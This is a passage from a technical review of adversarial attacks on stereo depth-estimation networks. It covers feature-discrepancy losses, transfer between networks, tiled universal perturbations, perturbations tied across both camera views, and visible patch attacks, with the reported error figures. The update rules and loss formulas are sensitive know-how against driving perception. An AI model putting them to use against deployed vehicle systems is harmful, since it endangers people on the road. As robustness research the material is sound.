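The measurements are consistent with the attack corrupting matching, but they don't establish it. The paper doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size, which would show whether the drop in the true match's similarity is specific to adversarial perturbations. It also doesn't measure the similarity of wrong matches. If the true match's similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the best wrong match stays at 0.5, the network can still pick the true match.

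### An attack on the features themselves

Pengfei Wang and colleagues made the mismatch an explicit goal of the attack in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks*. Their attack takes the left features F_L and the right features F_R from a chosen layer and shifts the right features by the disparity, so that corresponding points lie on top of each other:

F_Rw(u, v) = F_R(u − D_F(u, v), v)

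Here D_F is the disparity map, scaled down to the resolution of the layer. It can come from the ground truth or from the network's clean prediction. The feature loss is

ℓ_w = 1 − (F_L · F_Rw) / (‖F_L‖ × ‖F_Rw‖)

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The full attack maximises

ℓ = ℓ_d + λ × ℓ_w

where ℓ_d is the usual disparity loss and λ sets the weight of the feature term. (The printed formula adds the disparity in the shift, although the paper's text subtracts it. Copied literally, it would compare points that don't correspond, unless the code stores disparities as negative numbers.) An attacker can also compute ℓ_w on an image classifier, without access to any stereo network.

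These are the average disparity errors in pixels, with and without the feature term:

| Network | Attack | KITTI 2015, ℓ_d only | KITTI 2015, both | Scene Flow, ℓ_d only | Scene Flow, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | one step | 2.91 | 21.51 | 5.88 | 9.55 |
| AANet | iterative | 48.36 | 163.69 | 51.52 | 138.39 |
| DeepPruner | one step | 4.59 | 5.89 | 13.88 | 14.23 |
| DeepPruner | iterative | 179.13 | 179.34 | 170.71 | 170.73 |
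| CREStereo | one step | 1.66 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| CREStereo | iterative | 26.43 | 84.36 | 46.65 | 86.16 |

The feature term made the iterative attack far more damaging to AANet and CREStereo. On KITTI, it raised CREStereo's error from 26 to 84 pixels. The paper's main text doesn't state the perturbation budget, so the table is better for comparing the two losses than for comparing with other studies.

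The feature term added little to DeepPruner's error. Under the iterative attack, this is because the average error was already near its ceiling. The ceiling doesn't explain the result for the one-step attack, which produces far lower errors. With that attack, the feature term raised DeepPruner's error by 28% on KITTI and by less than 3% on Scene Flow, while AANet's error rose sevenfold on KITTI. The ordinary attack may already drive DeepPruner's features apart, or DeepPruner may depend less on their similarity. The published scores fit either explanation.

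### Shallow layers and deep layers

Wang and colleagues also ran one-step attacks with the feature loss alone, using a shallow, a middle or a deep layer. These are the D1 errors on KITTI, in percent, next to those of the ordinary attack:

| Network | Disparity loss | Shallow features | Middle features | Deep features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 34.36 | 27.95 | 26.70 | 22.98 |
| DeepPruner | 56.76 | 29.34 | 16.30 | 21.34 |
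| CREStereo | 7.80 | 18.45 | 12.56 | 6.04 |

Attacking the shallow layer gave the highest D1 error for all three networks, on both Scene Flow and KITTI. It also gave the highest average error for every network except AANet, where attacking the middle layer did.

The shallow attack ignores the network's output disparity, yet on both datasets it gave all three networks a higher average error than the attack that maximises disparity error directly. For CREStereo on KITTI, it also more than doubled the number of wrong pixels. The paper doesn't stress these results, which show that making corresponding features dissimilar is enough to cause large disparity errors. But they don't prove that ordinary attacks work the same way.

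Wang and colleagues think shallow layers matter most because a mismatch there spreads to all later layers. The one-step method could also explain part of the effect. It relies on the linear approximation, which is more accurate for a shallow layer because fewer nonlinear operations lie between that layer and the image. Repeating the comparison with an iterative attack would help distinguish the two explanations.

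In white-box tests, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* found that patches aimed at later stages, such as cost aggregation and disparity regression, were generally more effective than patches aimed at feature extraction. The paper attributes this to later stages repairing some of the damage done to earlier ones. This doesn't strictly conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that shallow features are the best target, because they compared layers within feature extraction, while the patch study compared feature extraction with the stages after it. The patches were also visible and had to look the same to both cameras. Still, Wang and colleagues' finding may not hold for every kind of attack.

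Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of corresponding features as well, averaged over all the layers that the two views share. With the attack on the shallow layer, it changed as follows:

| Network | Clean similarity | Attacked similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREStereo | 0.759 | 0.539 | 29.0% |
| DeepPruner | 0.715 | 0.563 | 21.2% |
| AANet | 0.793 | 0.712 | 10.2% |

Some drop in similarity was inevitable because the attack maximises dissimilarity at one layer, so the drop across the other layers is more informative. CREStereo's features changed the most, but its disparity error under the one-step shallow attack was the smallest of the three (1.68 pixels on KITTI, against 3.43 for AANet and 5.66 for DeepPruner). The drop in similarity therefore doesn't predict how much the attack damages a network. Wang and colleagues suggest that CREStereo's coarse-to-fine refinement weakens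 the disturbance, which would fit these numbers, although enough attack steps overcame the refinement.

### From matching scores to disparity

A drop in similarity does harm when a wrong candidate comes close to the right one or overtakes it. Suppose that a distant wall has a true disparity of 2 pixels and that the only other serious candidate is 50 pixels, where Berger and colleagues found the false peak. If the matching scores of the two candidates are a and b, the weighted average at the end of the network gives

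d̂ = (2 × e^a + 50 × e^b) / (e^a + e^b)

With the resized KITTI images from the previous section, the output changes like this as the attack lowers the correct score and raises the wrong one:

| Score for 2 pixels | Score for 50 pixels | Output disparity | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.1 pixels | 95 m |
| 7 | 3 | 2.9 pixels | 70 m |
| 6 | 4 | 7.7 pixels | 26 m |
| 5 | 5 | 26 pixels | 7.7 m |
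| 4 | 6 | 44.3 pixels | 4.5 m |

The first change of one point in each score moves the output by less than a pixel, which D1 would not count as an error. Changing the scores from 6 and 4 to 4 and 6 moves it by 37 pixels. A steep section like this could explain why PSMNet's average error under PGD rose ninefold between budgets of 0.002 and 0.005. Score changes of this size are plausible, because a perturbation of 0.02 could move a score by 3.63 in the earlier example of an 11 × 11 window, and a tie here needs only 3 points.

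The wrong match can distort the output without scoring higher than the correct one. If the two score equally, the output is 26 pixels, a disparity that fits neither candidate. Similar ambiguity already occurs on ordinary images. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Cross-Entropy Loss for Stereo Matching* (2023) reports more than one peak in the probabilities at over half of the pixels on object edges. At those pixels, an attacker only has to strengthen an existing false peak.

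*CFNet* (2021) presents a network that uses the spread of the probabilities to estimate how likely an error is. This estimate would give a clear warning for scores of 5 and 5, but not for scores of 2 and 8, because the probabilities would be as concentrated as on the clean image, though around the wrong disparity.

Averaging makes the damage begin earlier, but it is only part of the cause. A network that picked the highest score would give the right answer until the scores tied and then jump to 50 pixels. CREStereo updates its disparity map repeatedly instead of averaging over all candidates, and the iterative attack still made it fail.

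The patch study tested the role of ambiguity more directly, with an attack that pushed the probabilities in the cost volume towards a wave with several peaks rather than towards a particular false disparity. In the white-box setting, this attack did about as much damage as attacks on the other stages.

The example also suggests how an attack on features can cause larger disparity errors than an attack on disparity itself. At scores of 8 and 2, the smooth L1 loss rises by only 0.014 per unit increase in the wrong score, because both the softmax and the loss are almost flat there. At 5 and 5, it rises by 12 per unit, more than 800 times as fast. Pixels where the network is already unsure therefore largely determine the direction of an attack on the disparity loss. The feature loss also has a useful gradient at confident pixels, because even on clean images the average similarity is only 0.7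 to 0.8. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but comparing the gradients of the two losses pixel by pixel would be easy.

### Corrupted matching or corrupted filling-in?

Wong and colleagues originally proposed a different mechanism for DeepPruner and AANet. The design of these networks determines how they compare features, so the perturbation should mainly corrupt the learned part, which fills in disparities where matching is ambiguous. Berger and colleagues add that the weights used to fill in these disparities operate on features the perturbation has changed.

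The evidence for corrupted filling-in is that errors are worst in classes such as sky, vegetation and road. This is only a correlation, and a single mechanism could produce errors both there and elsewhere. Suppose the correct and wrong matches score 5 and 2 on a patch of road, where the match is less distinctive, compared with 8 and 2 on the textured wall. The clean output for the road is 4.3 pixels. If an attack lowers the correct score by one and raises the wrong one by one, the road's output becomes 14.9 pixels, while the wall's becomes only 2.9. The road fails first because its correct match had a smaller lead, even with no separate fault in the filling-in.

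Separating matching from filling-in requires changing one and leaving the other alone. Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021) came close to this in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, an earlier version of their 2022 paper. They replaced the learned matching features with the census transform, a hand-designed method that records whether each neighbouring pixel is at least as bright as the central one. The matching cost is the share of these comparisons that differ between the two views. The network still used learned features of the left image as context for filling in.

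An iterative attack with a budget of 0.03 gave this network an average error of 1.81 pixels, compared with 91.08 for PSMNet. Removing the learned context raised the error slightly, to 2.36 pixels, which suggests that the context isn't the main weakness. Cheng, Healey and Wu conclude that most of the vulnerability comes from matching.

Their experiment is the best intervention so far on a stereo network, but it probably overstates the case for two reasons:

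- The scores leave out regions hidden from one camera, where filling in is the only option. Errors there would not have counted.
- The census transform has no usable gradient, because a brightness comparison gives only 0 or 1. The attack used a smooth substitute so steep that its slope rounds to zero for two pixels just one grey level apart. It therefore had little guidance on how to change the census patterns, and a better attack might do more damage.

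A third explanation is that PSMNet fails so easily because it lacks explicit matching, which DeepPruner and AANet have. The ranking of the three networks fits this explanation, but they also differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues followed up on the idea by retraining networks with other components. Explicit matching gives at most partial protection, since an attack of 40 steps with a budget of 0.02 made DeepPruner's estimates wrong at every scored pixel.

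Results from optical flow call for more caution, because explicit matching was the weak point there. Ranjan and colleagues found that flow networks with an encoder-decoder layout, which shrinks the image to coarse features and then expands them again, were especially sensitive to visible patches. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) showed that this layout was not the root cause. It compared FlowNetC, which correlates the features of two video frames, with FlowNetS, which has the same general layout but skips this step. A patch covering 2.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's average error from 11.50 to 52.66 pixels at the worst position, but FlowNetS's only from 14.33 to 17.35.

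They then traced the damage by swapping features. For each attacked image, they made a copy with a patch of harmless noise in the same place. They ran both versions through FlowNetC and replaced the output of one part of the attacked network with the output from the harmless version:

| Replaced part of FlowNetC | Average error (pixels) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.95 |
| Features before the correlation | 11.31 |
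| Output of the correlation | 12.67 |
| Features that bypass the correlation | 28.36 |

Replacing the correlation output removed nearly all the damage, while replacing the features that bypass it removed none, so the damage passed through the matching step. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to repetitive patterns in the patch, which match equally well at many shifts. A hand-drawn patch of black and white stripes worked almost as well as an optimised one. Each feature in FlowNetC depends on a window of only 31 by 31 pixels, so a large patch can fill it. When Schrodi and colleagues enlarged the window to 103 by 103 pixels and improved the training, the worst-case error under the striped patch fell from 46.12 to 13.08 pixels.

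This remedy does not work against faint perturbations. Schrodi and colleagues also attacked RAFT and other networks that resist patches. With changes to the whole image and a budget of 0.02, they could steer the networks' output towards an arbitrary motion field. A wide window helps against a small disturbance because it takes in the intact area around it, but an attack that changes every pixel leaves no area intact.

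The swapping method, however, would work just as well on a stereo network under a faint perturbation. Nobody appears to have published such a test. FoundationStereo would be a good candidate because its cost volume contains both correlations and stacked features. Replacing only the correlations with their clean values would show how much of the damage comes from explicit matching, and replacing only the stacked features would show how much comes from the rest.

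## Does a perturbation work on other images and other networks?

An attacker without access to the target network has to rely on perturbations transferring from another network. Wong and colleagues measured this transfer for every pairing of their three networks. With the one-step attack at a budget of 0.02, PSMNet's D1 error was 97.33% for perturbations computed on PSMNet itself, 53.55% for those computed on AANet, and 55.47% for those computed on DeepPruner. The transferred perturbations were less effective but still left errors in more than half of the scored pixels.

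The 40-step attack does more damage to its own network but transferred less well. These are its D1 errors on KITTI 2015, in percent, at the same budget:

| Computed on | Applied to PSMNet | Applied to DeepPruner | Applied to AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 100 | 13.74 | 8.46 |
| DeepPruner | 31.20 | 100 | 5.81 |
| AANet | 48.08 | 22.25 | about 87 |
| No perturbation | 3.27 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

Taking more steps lowers the error on another network by widely varying amounts. On PSMNet, the error fell only from 53.55% to 48.08% for perturbations made for AANet, but from 55.47% to 31.20% for those made for DeepPruner.

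### Why do stronger attacks transfer less?

Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The first gradient describes how the loss changes near the clean image, where networks trained for the same task probably agree to some extent. The later steps exploit finer details of one network's loss that another network doesn't share.

The size of the perturbation may also matter. The iterative perturbation for PSMNet had little more than a third of the one-step perturbation's total size. This didn't matter on PSMNet because the smaller changes fitted that network so well, but on another network they lose much of that fit and are still small. Scaling both perturbations to the same average size before transferring them would separate the effect of size from that of fit, but Wong and colleagues don't report such a test.

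### Why does transfer work better in one direction?

Perturbations computed on AANet gave DeepPruner an error of 22.25%, but perturbations computed on DeepPruner gave AANet only 5.81%, partly because AANet is harder to damage with any of these attacks. The source network also matters. AANet's perturbations harmed PSMNet more than DeepPruner's did, and they harmed DeepPruner more than PSMNet's did, even though DeepPruner keeps PSMNet's general design.

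Wong and colleagues suggest that the type of convolution is responsible. AANet has only 2D convolutions, which PSMNet and DeepPruner also use to extract features, so an attack on AANet concentrates on layers that all three networks have. Attacks on PSMNet and DeepPruner also target 3D convolutions, which AANet lacks.

Their own results on KITTI 2012 count against this. PSMNet's perturbations generally transferred best there, although the network designs had not changed. The images had changed, and so had the trained weights of PSMNet and AANet. Which network makes the best source therefore seems to depend on more than its architecture.

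On both datasets, one-step perturbations computed on PSMNet did more damage to AANet than those computed on AANet itself. If the linear approximation held, no perturbation within the budget could do more damage than the one that follows AANet's own gradient. AANet's gradient at the clean image must therefore be a poor predictor of what harms it when the perturbation has size 0.02. This fits the jump in its error from 42% to about 87% when the attack takes 40 steps, and it means that a one-step test overstates AANet's robustness.

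### Random resizing

Changing the images slightly during the attack can reduce overfitting, because the perturbation then can't rely on the exact position of every pixel. Xie and colleagues introduced this method, called diverse inputs, for image classifiers, and Wong and colleagues adapted it to stereo. At each step, with a probability of one half, the attack scales the height and width of the images by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1 and adds black borders to restore the original size. It then computes the gradient and updates the perturbation as usual.

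A classifier's correct answer stays the same when the image shrinks, because a smaller cat is still a cat. A disparity map has to change in two ways. It must shrink and move along with the image, and its values must also shrink, because disparity is a distance in pixels:

ŷ = w × φ(y, h, w)

Here y is the true disparity map, φ is the resizing and padding, and h and w are the factors for height and width. Disparity is horizontal, so only w multiplies the disparity values. If w is 0.9, a true disparity of 40 pixels becomes 36. Without this correction, the attack would treat a correct output of 36 pixels as a 4-pixel error.

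Both views also need identical borders. If the left image had 5 more black columns on its left side than the right image, every disparity would grow by 5 pixels. If one image had more black rows at the top than the other, matching points would be on different rows.

Resizing improved transfer for both iterative attacks. Without momentum, it also made the perturbation less damaging to the network on which it was computed, which Wong and colleagues attribute to noise in the gradients. Adding momentum largely prevented this, probably because averaging over several steps smooths out the noise. Resizing with momentum transferred best of all the iterative attacks and took 33 seconds per stereo pair, about one second more than momentum alone.

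### The next video frame

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation still works after a small change in the scene. They computed one-step perturbations with a maximum size of 0.002 for one stereo pair and added them to the next pair in the same video. The disparity estimates were still wrong for the sky and some of the vegetation. The perturbations had no effect where objects had moved a long way or something new had come into view.

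Geometry explains much of this. KITTI's cameras record ten pairs per second, so a car travelling at 36 km/h moves one metre between frames. In the resized images, which have a focal length of 372 pixels, a point 3 metres to the side moves by about 12 pixels if it is 10 metres ahead, but by only a tenth of a pixel if it is 100 metres ahead. The perturbation therefore stays aligned with the distant background but not with nearby objects beside the road.

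They judged the results only by eye, because KITTI has no true disparities for the second frame. They could have measured the effect by comparing the network's output with its prediction for the same frame without the perturbation. They did not expect a perturbation made for one scene to work on a different scene, but an attacker can also make a single perturbation for many scenes.

### One pattern for every image

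A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that works on most images. The idea comes from image classification, where *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that such patterns also transfer between networks. A pattern computed on the VGG-19 network fooled every other tested network on more than 53% of images.

Berger and colleagues brought the idea to stereo in 2022. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes once through about 47,000 KITTI stereo pairs. For each pair, it takes these steps:

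1. Add the current perturbation to both images and run the network.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each image, using the network's clean prediction as the reference.
3. Clip every entry of g to the range from −α to α, so that no single pair can change the pattern much.
4. Add the result to the perturbation and clip the sum to the budget.

For either view, the update is

v ← clip(v + clip(g, −α, α), −ε, ε)

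The perturbation is thus a running sum of small gradients from thousands of scenes. It builds up changes that help on most scenes, because changes that help on one scene and hurt on the next tend to cancel. The researchers tried values of α from 0.00005 to 0.0008. It then takes between 25 and 400 pairs pushing a colour value the same way to reach a budget of 0.02, so a few scenes can't determine the pattern.

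Unlike the sign methods, this update takes a small step for a value with a small slope, and the clipping limits only the large steps.

KITTI scenes resemble one another, with road at the bottom and sky at the top, and a full-size perturbation picks this up. Berger and colleagues could see the shape of a road in the one for PSMNet. To prevent this, they computed a tile of 64 by 64 pixels for each view and repeated it across the image, 4 times vertically and 10 times horizontally. Before each update, they averaged the gradient over all 40 positions:

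ḡ = (1/40) × Σ g(i, j)

where g(i, j) is the part of the gradient that falls on the tile at position (i, j). A change to the tile therefore has to work on road, trees and sky alike. The tiles for both views contain 24,576 numbers in total, a fortieth of a full-size perturbation.

### How much damage does it do?

Each network in this table faces the tiled pattern computed on that network. The scores are D1 errors on KITTI 2015, in percent:

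| Network | Clean | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.47 | 7.62 | 48.43 |
| DeepPruner | 1.28 | 8.90 | 52.74 |
| PSMNet | 4.25 | 28.97 | 87.72 |

At a budget of 0.002, universal patterns had a negligible effect, while a one-step perturbation tailored to each stereo pair caused an error of 38% in PSMNet. A universal pattern needs more than the middle budget of 1.3 grey levels to cause large errors in all three networks. At the largest budget, 5 grey levels, it may be visible on a smooth sky, particularly because it repeats in a regular grid. Berger and colleagues call their patterns "quasi-imperceptible" but don't report a test with viewers.

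At 0.02, the universal pattern for AANet did slightly more damage than the tailored one-step attack in the earlier study, which reached 42.09%, but much less than the 40-step attack. No universal pattern reached 100% on any network, so parts of every disparity map stayed usable.

The patterns transferred well between networks. The one computed on AANet gave PSMNet an error of 61.66% and DeepPruner an error of 52.66%, almost the same as DeepPruner's own pattern did. Perturbations that the 40-step attack computed on AANet for each image separately gave DeepPruner an error of only 22.25%. A pattern that works on thousands of images may transfer better because it relies on weaknesses that other networks share, but it may also be larger on average, and neither study gives the figures needed to check.

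Berger and colleagues needed 5.5 hours on one graphics card to compute the pattern for AANet and 12 hours for PSMNet. Once computed, a pattern only has to be added to the images. The patterns for AANet and PSMNet stayed effective when computed from only 21% of the pairs, which is about a quarter of an hour of driving at ten frames per second, but the pattern for DeepPruner needed more data.

### From streets to rendered objects

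FlyingThings3D, with its everyday objects floating in front of random backgrounds, looks nothing like a street. Berger and colleagues added the patterns computed on KITTI to these images, at a budget of 0.02, and tested versions of the networks trained on Scene Flow instead of KITTI. These are the average errors in pixels:

| Network | Clean | Pattern from the same design | Pattern from AANet |
|---|---|---|---|
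| AANet | 1.30 | 9.47 | 9.47 |
| DeepPruner | 1.25 | 14.77 | 6.60 |
| PSMNet | 1.27 | 18.88 | 6.86 |

The patterns still raised every error at least fivefold, even when both the images and the network design changed. Transfer was again uneven. For example, DeepPruner's pattern raised AANet's error only to 4.49 pixels.

This is good evidence that the patterns don't depend on street scenes. It is weaker evidence that they work on independently trained weights. Researchers usually make the KITTI version of a network by fine-tuning its Scene Flow version, so the two versions may share weaknesses.

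The test on FlyingThings3D also decided the tile size. On KITTI, tiles of 16 and 32 pixels did the least damage, and a tile of 128 pixels did only negligibly more than one of 64. On the rendered images, the 64-pixel tile was clearly better. With patterns computed on AANet at 0.02, the D1 errors in percent were:

| Size of the pattern | AANet | DeepPruner | PSMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 46.14 | 34.87 | 31.93 |
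| 128 × 128 | 40.84 | 27.89 | 29.33 |
| 256 × 640 (no repetition) | 36.09 | 23.28 | 25.35 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that larger patterns adapt too closely to the layout of the training scenes. *DepthVanish* attributes part of the effect to repetition itself, because a repeating pattern matches equally well at many shifts, which makes the true match ambiguous. If this ambiguity were the main cause, the smallest tiles should have worked best, since they repeat most often, and the full-size pattern should have failed on KITTI, where it was among the most effective.

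Repeating the tile might still affect the errors. Under AANet's pattern, the false disparities in PSMNet's output peaked near 50 and 110 pixels. These peaks are about as far apart as the tile is wide (64 pixels), as we would expect if the network sometimes matched the pattern instead of the scene. This could be a coincidence, and testing a 128-pixel tile would show whether the spacing changes with tile width.

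### An attack computed on an image classifier

*Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* describes an attack that, unlike those above, doesn't need a stereo network to create the perturbation. Pengfei Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard network for labelling photographs, and perturbed the left and right images to make its features at corresponding points as different as possible. They then tested the perturbed images on three stereo networks.

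The attacker needs to know which points in the two images correspond, and so must first get disparities from a laser scanner or a conventional matching algorithm.

The paper reports the results as percentage increases, which look dramatic because the clean errors are so small. AANet's D1 error on KITTI rose by 507%, for instance, but from a starting point of 1.11%:

1.11% × (1 + 5.07) ≈ 6.7%

Converting all the results for the most effective layer in the same way gives these errors before and after the attack:

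| Network | KITTI 2015, EPE (pixels) | KITTI 2015, D1 (%) | Scene Flow, EPE (pixels) | Scene Flow, D1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 0.42 → 0.93 | 1.1 → 6.7 | 1.81 → 3.30 | 5.3 → 19.9 |
| DeepPruner | 0.45 → 1.03 | 1.1 → 6.8 | 4.65 → 9.30 | 19.7 → 60.1 |
| CREStereo | 0.61 → 0.84 | 2.9 → 5.2 | 0.81 → 1.13 | 3.1 → 6.6 |

On KITTI, the average error stayed at about one pixel or less, and at least 93% of the scored pixels remained correct. Errors this small would probably matter little to a car relying on these disparity maps, except at long range, where a one-pixel error can change the estimated distance by many metres. By contrast, the standard one-step attack with full access gave AANet a D1 error of 34.36% and DeepPruner one of 56.76%.

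The 60.1% for DeepPruner on Scene Flow is the exception. This version of DeepPruner already had a high average error on the clean images, 4.65 pixels. Berger and colleagues measured 1.25 pixels for their version on FlyingThings3D, the largest part of the same dataset. The network in the 2024 test may have been poorly suited to these images, which would leave many pixels close to failing before the attack began.

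As with the white-box version, attacking the shallowest layer worked best. Attacking ResNet-18's deepest layer raised AANet's D1 error on KITTI only to 3.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers of most vision networks extract similar low-level features, whatever their task, so a mismatch there carries over to other networks. Attacking a random half of the shallow feature channels did slightly more damage to AANet and DeepPruner on KITTI than attacking all of them.

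### How universal is "universal"?

The evidence for universal stereo perturbations comes from tests of three networks, published between 2018 and 2020, on street photographs and images of rendered objects resized to 256 by 640 pixels. Berger and colleagues chose the networks to represent the variety in use at the time, but they say the method may fail on others. All three networks end by averaging over candidate disparities, which RAFT-Stereo doesn't do.

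The only published test of these patterns on later networks seems to be a comparison in *DepthVanish*. Yun Xing and colleagues pasted the universal pattern into KITTI scenes as a patch about a metre across, instead of adding it to the whole image. The patch had little effect, with average errors of 3.58 pixels on RAFT-Stereo and 1.30 pixels on STTR, the attention-based network.

That is almost no evidence of whether the newer networks are more robust, because the patch also failed on PSMNet, where the error was 5.28 pixels. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair to a pattern designed for whole images. Their D1 scores are even less informative, because they count a pixel as wrong only if it appears much too far away, whereas universal perturbations mostly make the scene appear too close.

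A direct test would be quick, because Berger and colleagues published their code and running FoundationStereo on 40 stereo pairs with the tile added takes about 20 seconds. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from related problems, and it suggests limited transfer. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* reports that visible patches optimised on one stereo network mostly fail on others, including recent ones.

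Optical flow offers a closer parallel, because researchers have tested faint universal perturbations on newer optical flow networks. Schrodi and colleagues found that these perturbations lack the severe effect of white-box attacks, although their attack took only five steps per update. Schmalfuss and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on which network is used to compute the perturbation. Universal perturbations computed on RAFT strongly affected GMA, a later network built on RAFT, and those computed on GMA strongly affected RAFT, but neither kind had much effect on other networks. Perturbations computed on SpyNet, an older and much smaller network, disturbed every network in the study.

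If stereo follows the same pattern, a perturbation computed on RAFT-Stereo would mainly work on closely related networks, and an attacker who doesn't know the target might do better to start with an old, simple network.

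## Do the attacks work when both cameras must see the same change?

Most of the attacks described so far add separate noise to the left and right images. A change to the scene can't do that, because something like a mark on a wall looks much the same to both cameras and appears at matching points in the two images. Perhaps stereo networks fail only because separate noise destroys the agreement between the images that matching relies on.

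### One change for each point in the scene

Cheng and colleagues tested this by tying the two perturbations together. Their attack computes a single array P and adds it to both images:

right image: I_R(x, y) + P(x, y)

left image: I_L(x, y) + P(x − D(x, y), y)

Here I_L and I_R are the clean images and D is the true disparity map. A left pixel in column 300 with a disparity of 40 gets the same change as the right pixel in column 260. If both become 5 grey levels brighter, the difference between them stays the same. The attack doesn't change left pixels that show points the right camera can't see. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD, with 20 steps of 0.01.

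Cheng and colleagues argue that a network that really matches the images should, if anything, do better under this attack, because the perturbation adds texture that is shifted between the views by exactly the right disparity.

The networks did much worse instead. These are the average disparity errors in pixels on KITTI 2015. LEAStereo is a network whose layout came from an automated search.

| Network | Clean | Same change, 0.03 | Same change, 0.06 | Separate changes, 0.03 |
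|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.28 | 29.05 | 84.04 | 91.08 |
| GANet | 0.25 | 3.93 | 9.75 | 23.75 |
| LEAStereo | 0.37 | 4.02 | 11.38 | 14.71 |

At the same budget, tying the two images' perturbations together cut the error under attack by a factor of about three to six, but that error was still at least ten times the clean error. The networks had trained on many of these images, so the clean errors are unusually low, and the attacked errors could differ on new scenes.

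### A loophole in the right image

The constraint has a gap. The attack can change any pixel in the right image, including those that show something hidden from the left camera. These pixels have no partner, so the attack can use them to create false matches. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that also leaves the hidden parts of the right image alone. Their appendix describes the results as consistent with the main ones, but on KITTI the errors are far smaller. This table gives average errors in pixels at a budget of 0.03:

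| Network | KITTI, original rule | KITTI, stricter rule | Scene Flow, clean | Scene Flow, original rule | Scene Flow, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 29.05 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 12.37 | 12.32 |
| GANet | 3.93 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 11.52 | 14.37 |
| LEAStereo | 4.02 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 12.12 | 9.32 |

On KITTI, most of PSMNet's error disappeared under the stricter rule. Only 5% to 8% of the scored pixels were then wrong by more than 3 pixels, although 40% to 47% were wrong by more than 1. On the rendered Scene Flow images, the stricter rule made no consistent difference.

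Gaps in KITTI's laser measurements may explain why the two datasets differ. The formula can't pair pixels that lack a measurement, such as most of the sky. If the original attack could change those pixels in the right image and the stricter attack could not, the stricter rule excluded much more than the hidden regions. Scene Flow has a true disparity for every pixel, so it doesn't have this problem.

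I would therefore give the Scene Flow results more weight than the better-known KITTI figures. The Scene Flow results come from 1,000 test images, and errors under the stricter rule are still about 8 to 14 times those on clean images. But GANet's error rose when the rule became stricter, so the attack doesn't always find the worst perturbation.

### Should an equal change really help?

The claim that equal changes should help is too strong for faint textures. In the simple method from earlier, which compares the colours of two patches, an equal change doesn't affect the difference at the correct position. But it can lower the average difference at a wrong position by up to twice the budget, which is about 15 grey levels for a budget of 0.03. An attacker could flatten the faint texture of a road or add a pattern that repeats along the row, and even a method that really compares the two images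 might then pick the wrong position.

Cheng and colleagues' toy example largely avoids this objection. They placed a patch of random noise on a plain background and shifted the patch by a known disparity in the right image. Then they attacked only the patch, making equal changes in both views, so the left patch still has an exact copy at the correct position in the right image. If the noise covers the full range of colours, two unrelated spots differ by about 85 grey levels on average, far more than a faint change could remove.

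These are the average errors within the patch, in pixels, before and after the attack:

| True disparity | PSMNet | GANet | LEAStereo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.89 → 78.85 | 2.36 → 9.94 | 0.54 → 31.86 |
| 60 | 1.22 → 63.57 | 6.74 → 27.72 | 0.32 → 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.45 → 3.29 | 7.37 → 80.39 | 0.36 → 1.18 |
| 140 | 0.94 → 4.59 | 13.56 → 115.77 | 0.33 → 98.23 |
| 180 | 0.48 → 36.10 | 15.09 → 31.95 | 0.96 → 146.68 |

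The damage varies widely, and GANet was already struggling with the larger disparities before the attack. But LEAStereo located the clean patch to within a pixel in all five cases, and after the attack it missed by about 98 and 147 pixels in two of them. The attacked images still contained enough information to find the match, since the researchers' own census-transform network, which uses no learned context, kept its error below 0.3 pixels. These five artificial image pairs show that a network can miss an exact match, but not how often this happens in real scenes.

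### From equal changes to real surfaces

A physical attack must change both images equally, but that isn't enough. The array P fits only one camera position, pixel by pixel, so it no longer lines up with nearby surfaces once the car moves a metre. P also covers the whole view, and anyone painting it onto the scene would have to reproduce differences of 8 grey levels or less under changing light.

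Cheng and colleagues came closer to attacking real surfaces by perturbing only patches of 40 by 40 pixels in ten KITTI scenes. They chose fairly flat surfaces and kept the true disparities unchanged. With 100 steps and a budget of 0.03, the average error over the whole image rose from 0.28 to 0.80 pixels for PSMNet, from 0.25 to 1.84 for GANet and from 0.41 to 1.34 for LEAStereo.

One such patch covers about 0.3% of a KITTI image, yet the estimated disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels at between 4% and 9% of the scored pixels. Unless a scene contained many patches, the errors must have spread well beyond them. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack is physically realisable, but the researchers edited image files and didn't print anything.

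### Patches that anyone can see

Later studies put objects in front of real cameras, but none of them tried to hide the change. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether faint noise could work outside a computer.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* first tested patches made by adjusting individual pixels. Each patch had to appear at matching points in both views and work across many scenes. These patches seldom worked on other networks. The study tried 72 pairings of a source network with a different target network. The D1 error inside the patch stayed below 10% in 61 of them when the attack targeted feature extraction, and in all 72 when it targeted cost aggregation or the final disparity.

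The same study then introduces PatchHunter, which builds patches from nine visual attributes, such as shape, colour, texture and blur, instead of adjusting pixels. The attributes allow about 44,000 combinations. A learning program tries up to 800 of them and keeps the one that causes the most errors. PatchHunter needs the output of the target network, or of a substitute, but no gradients.

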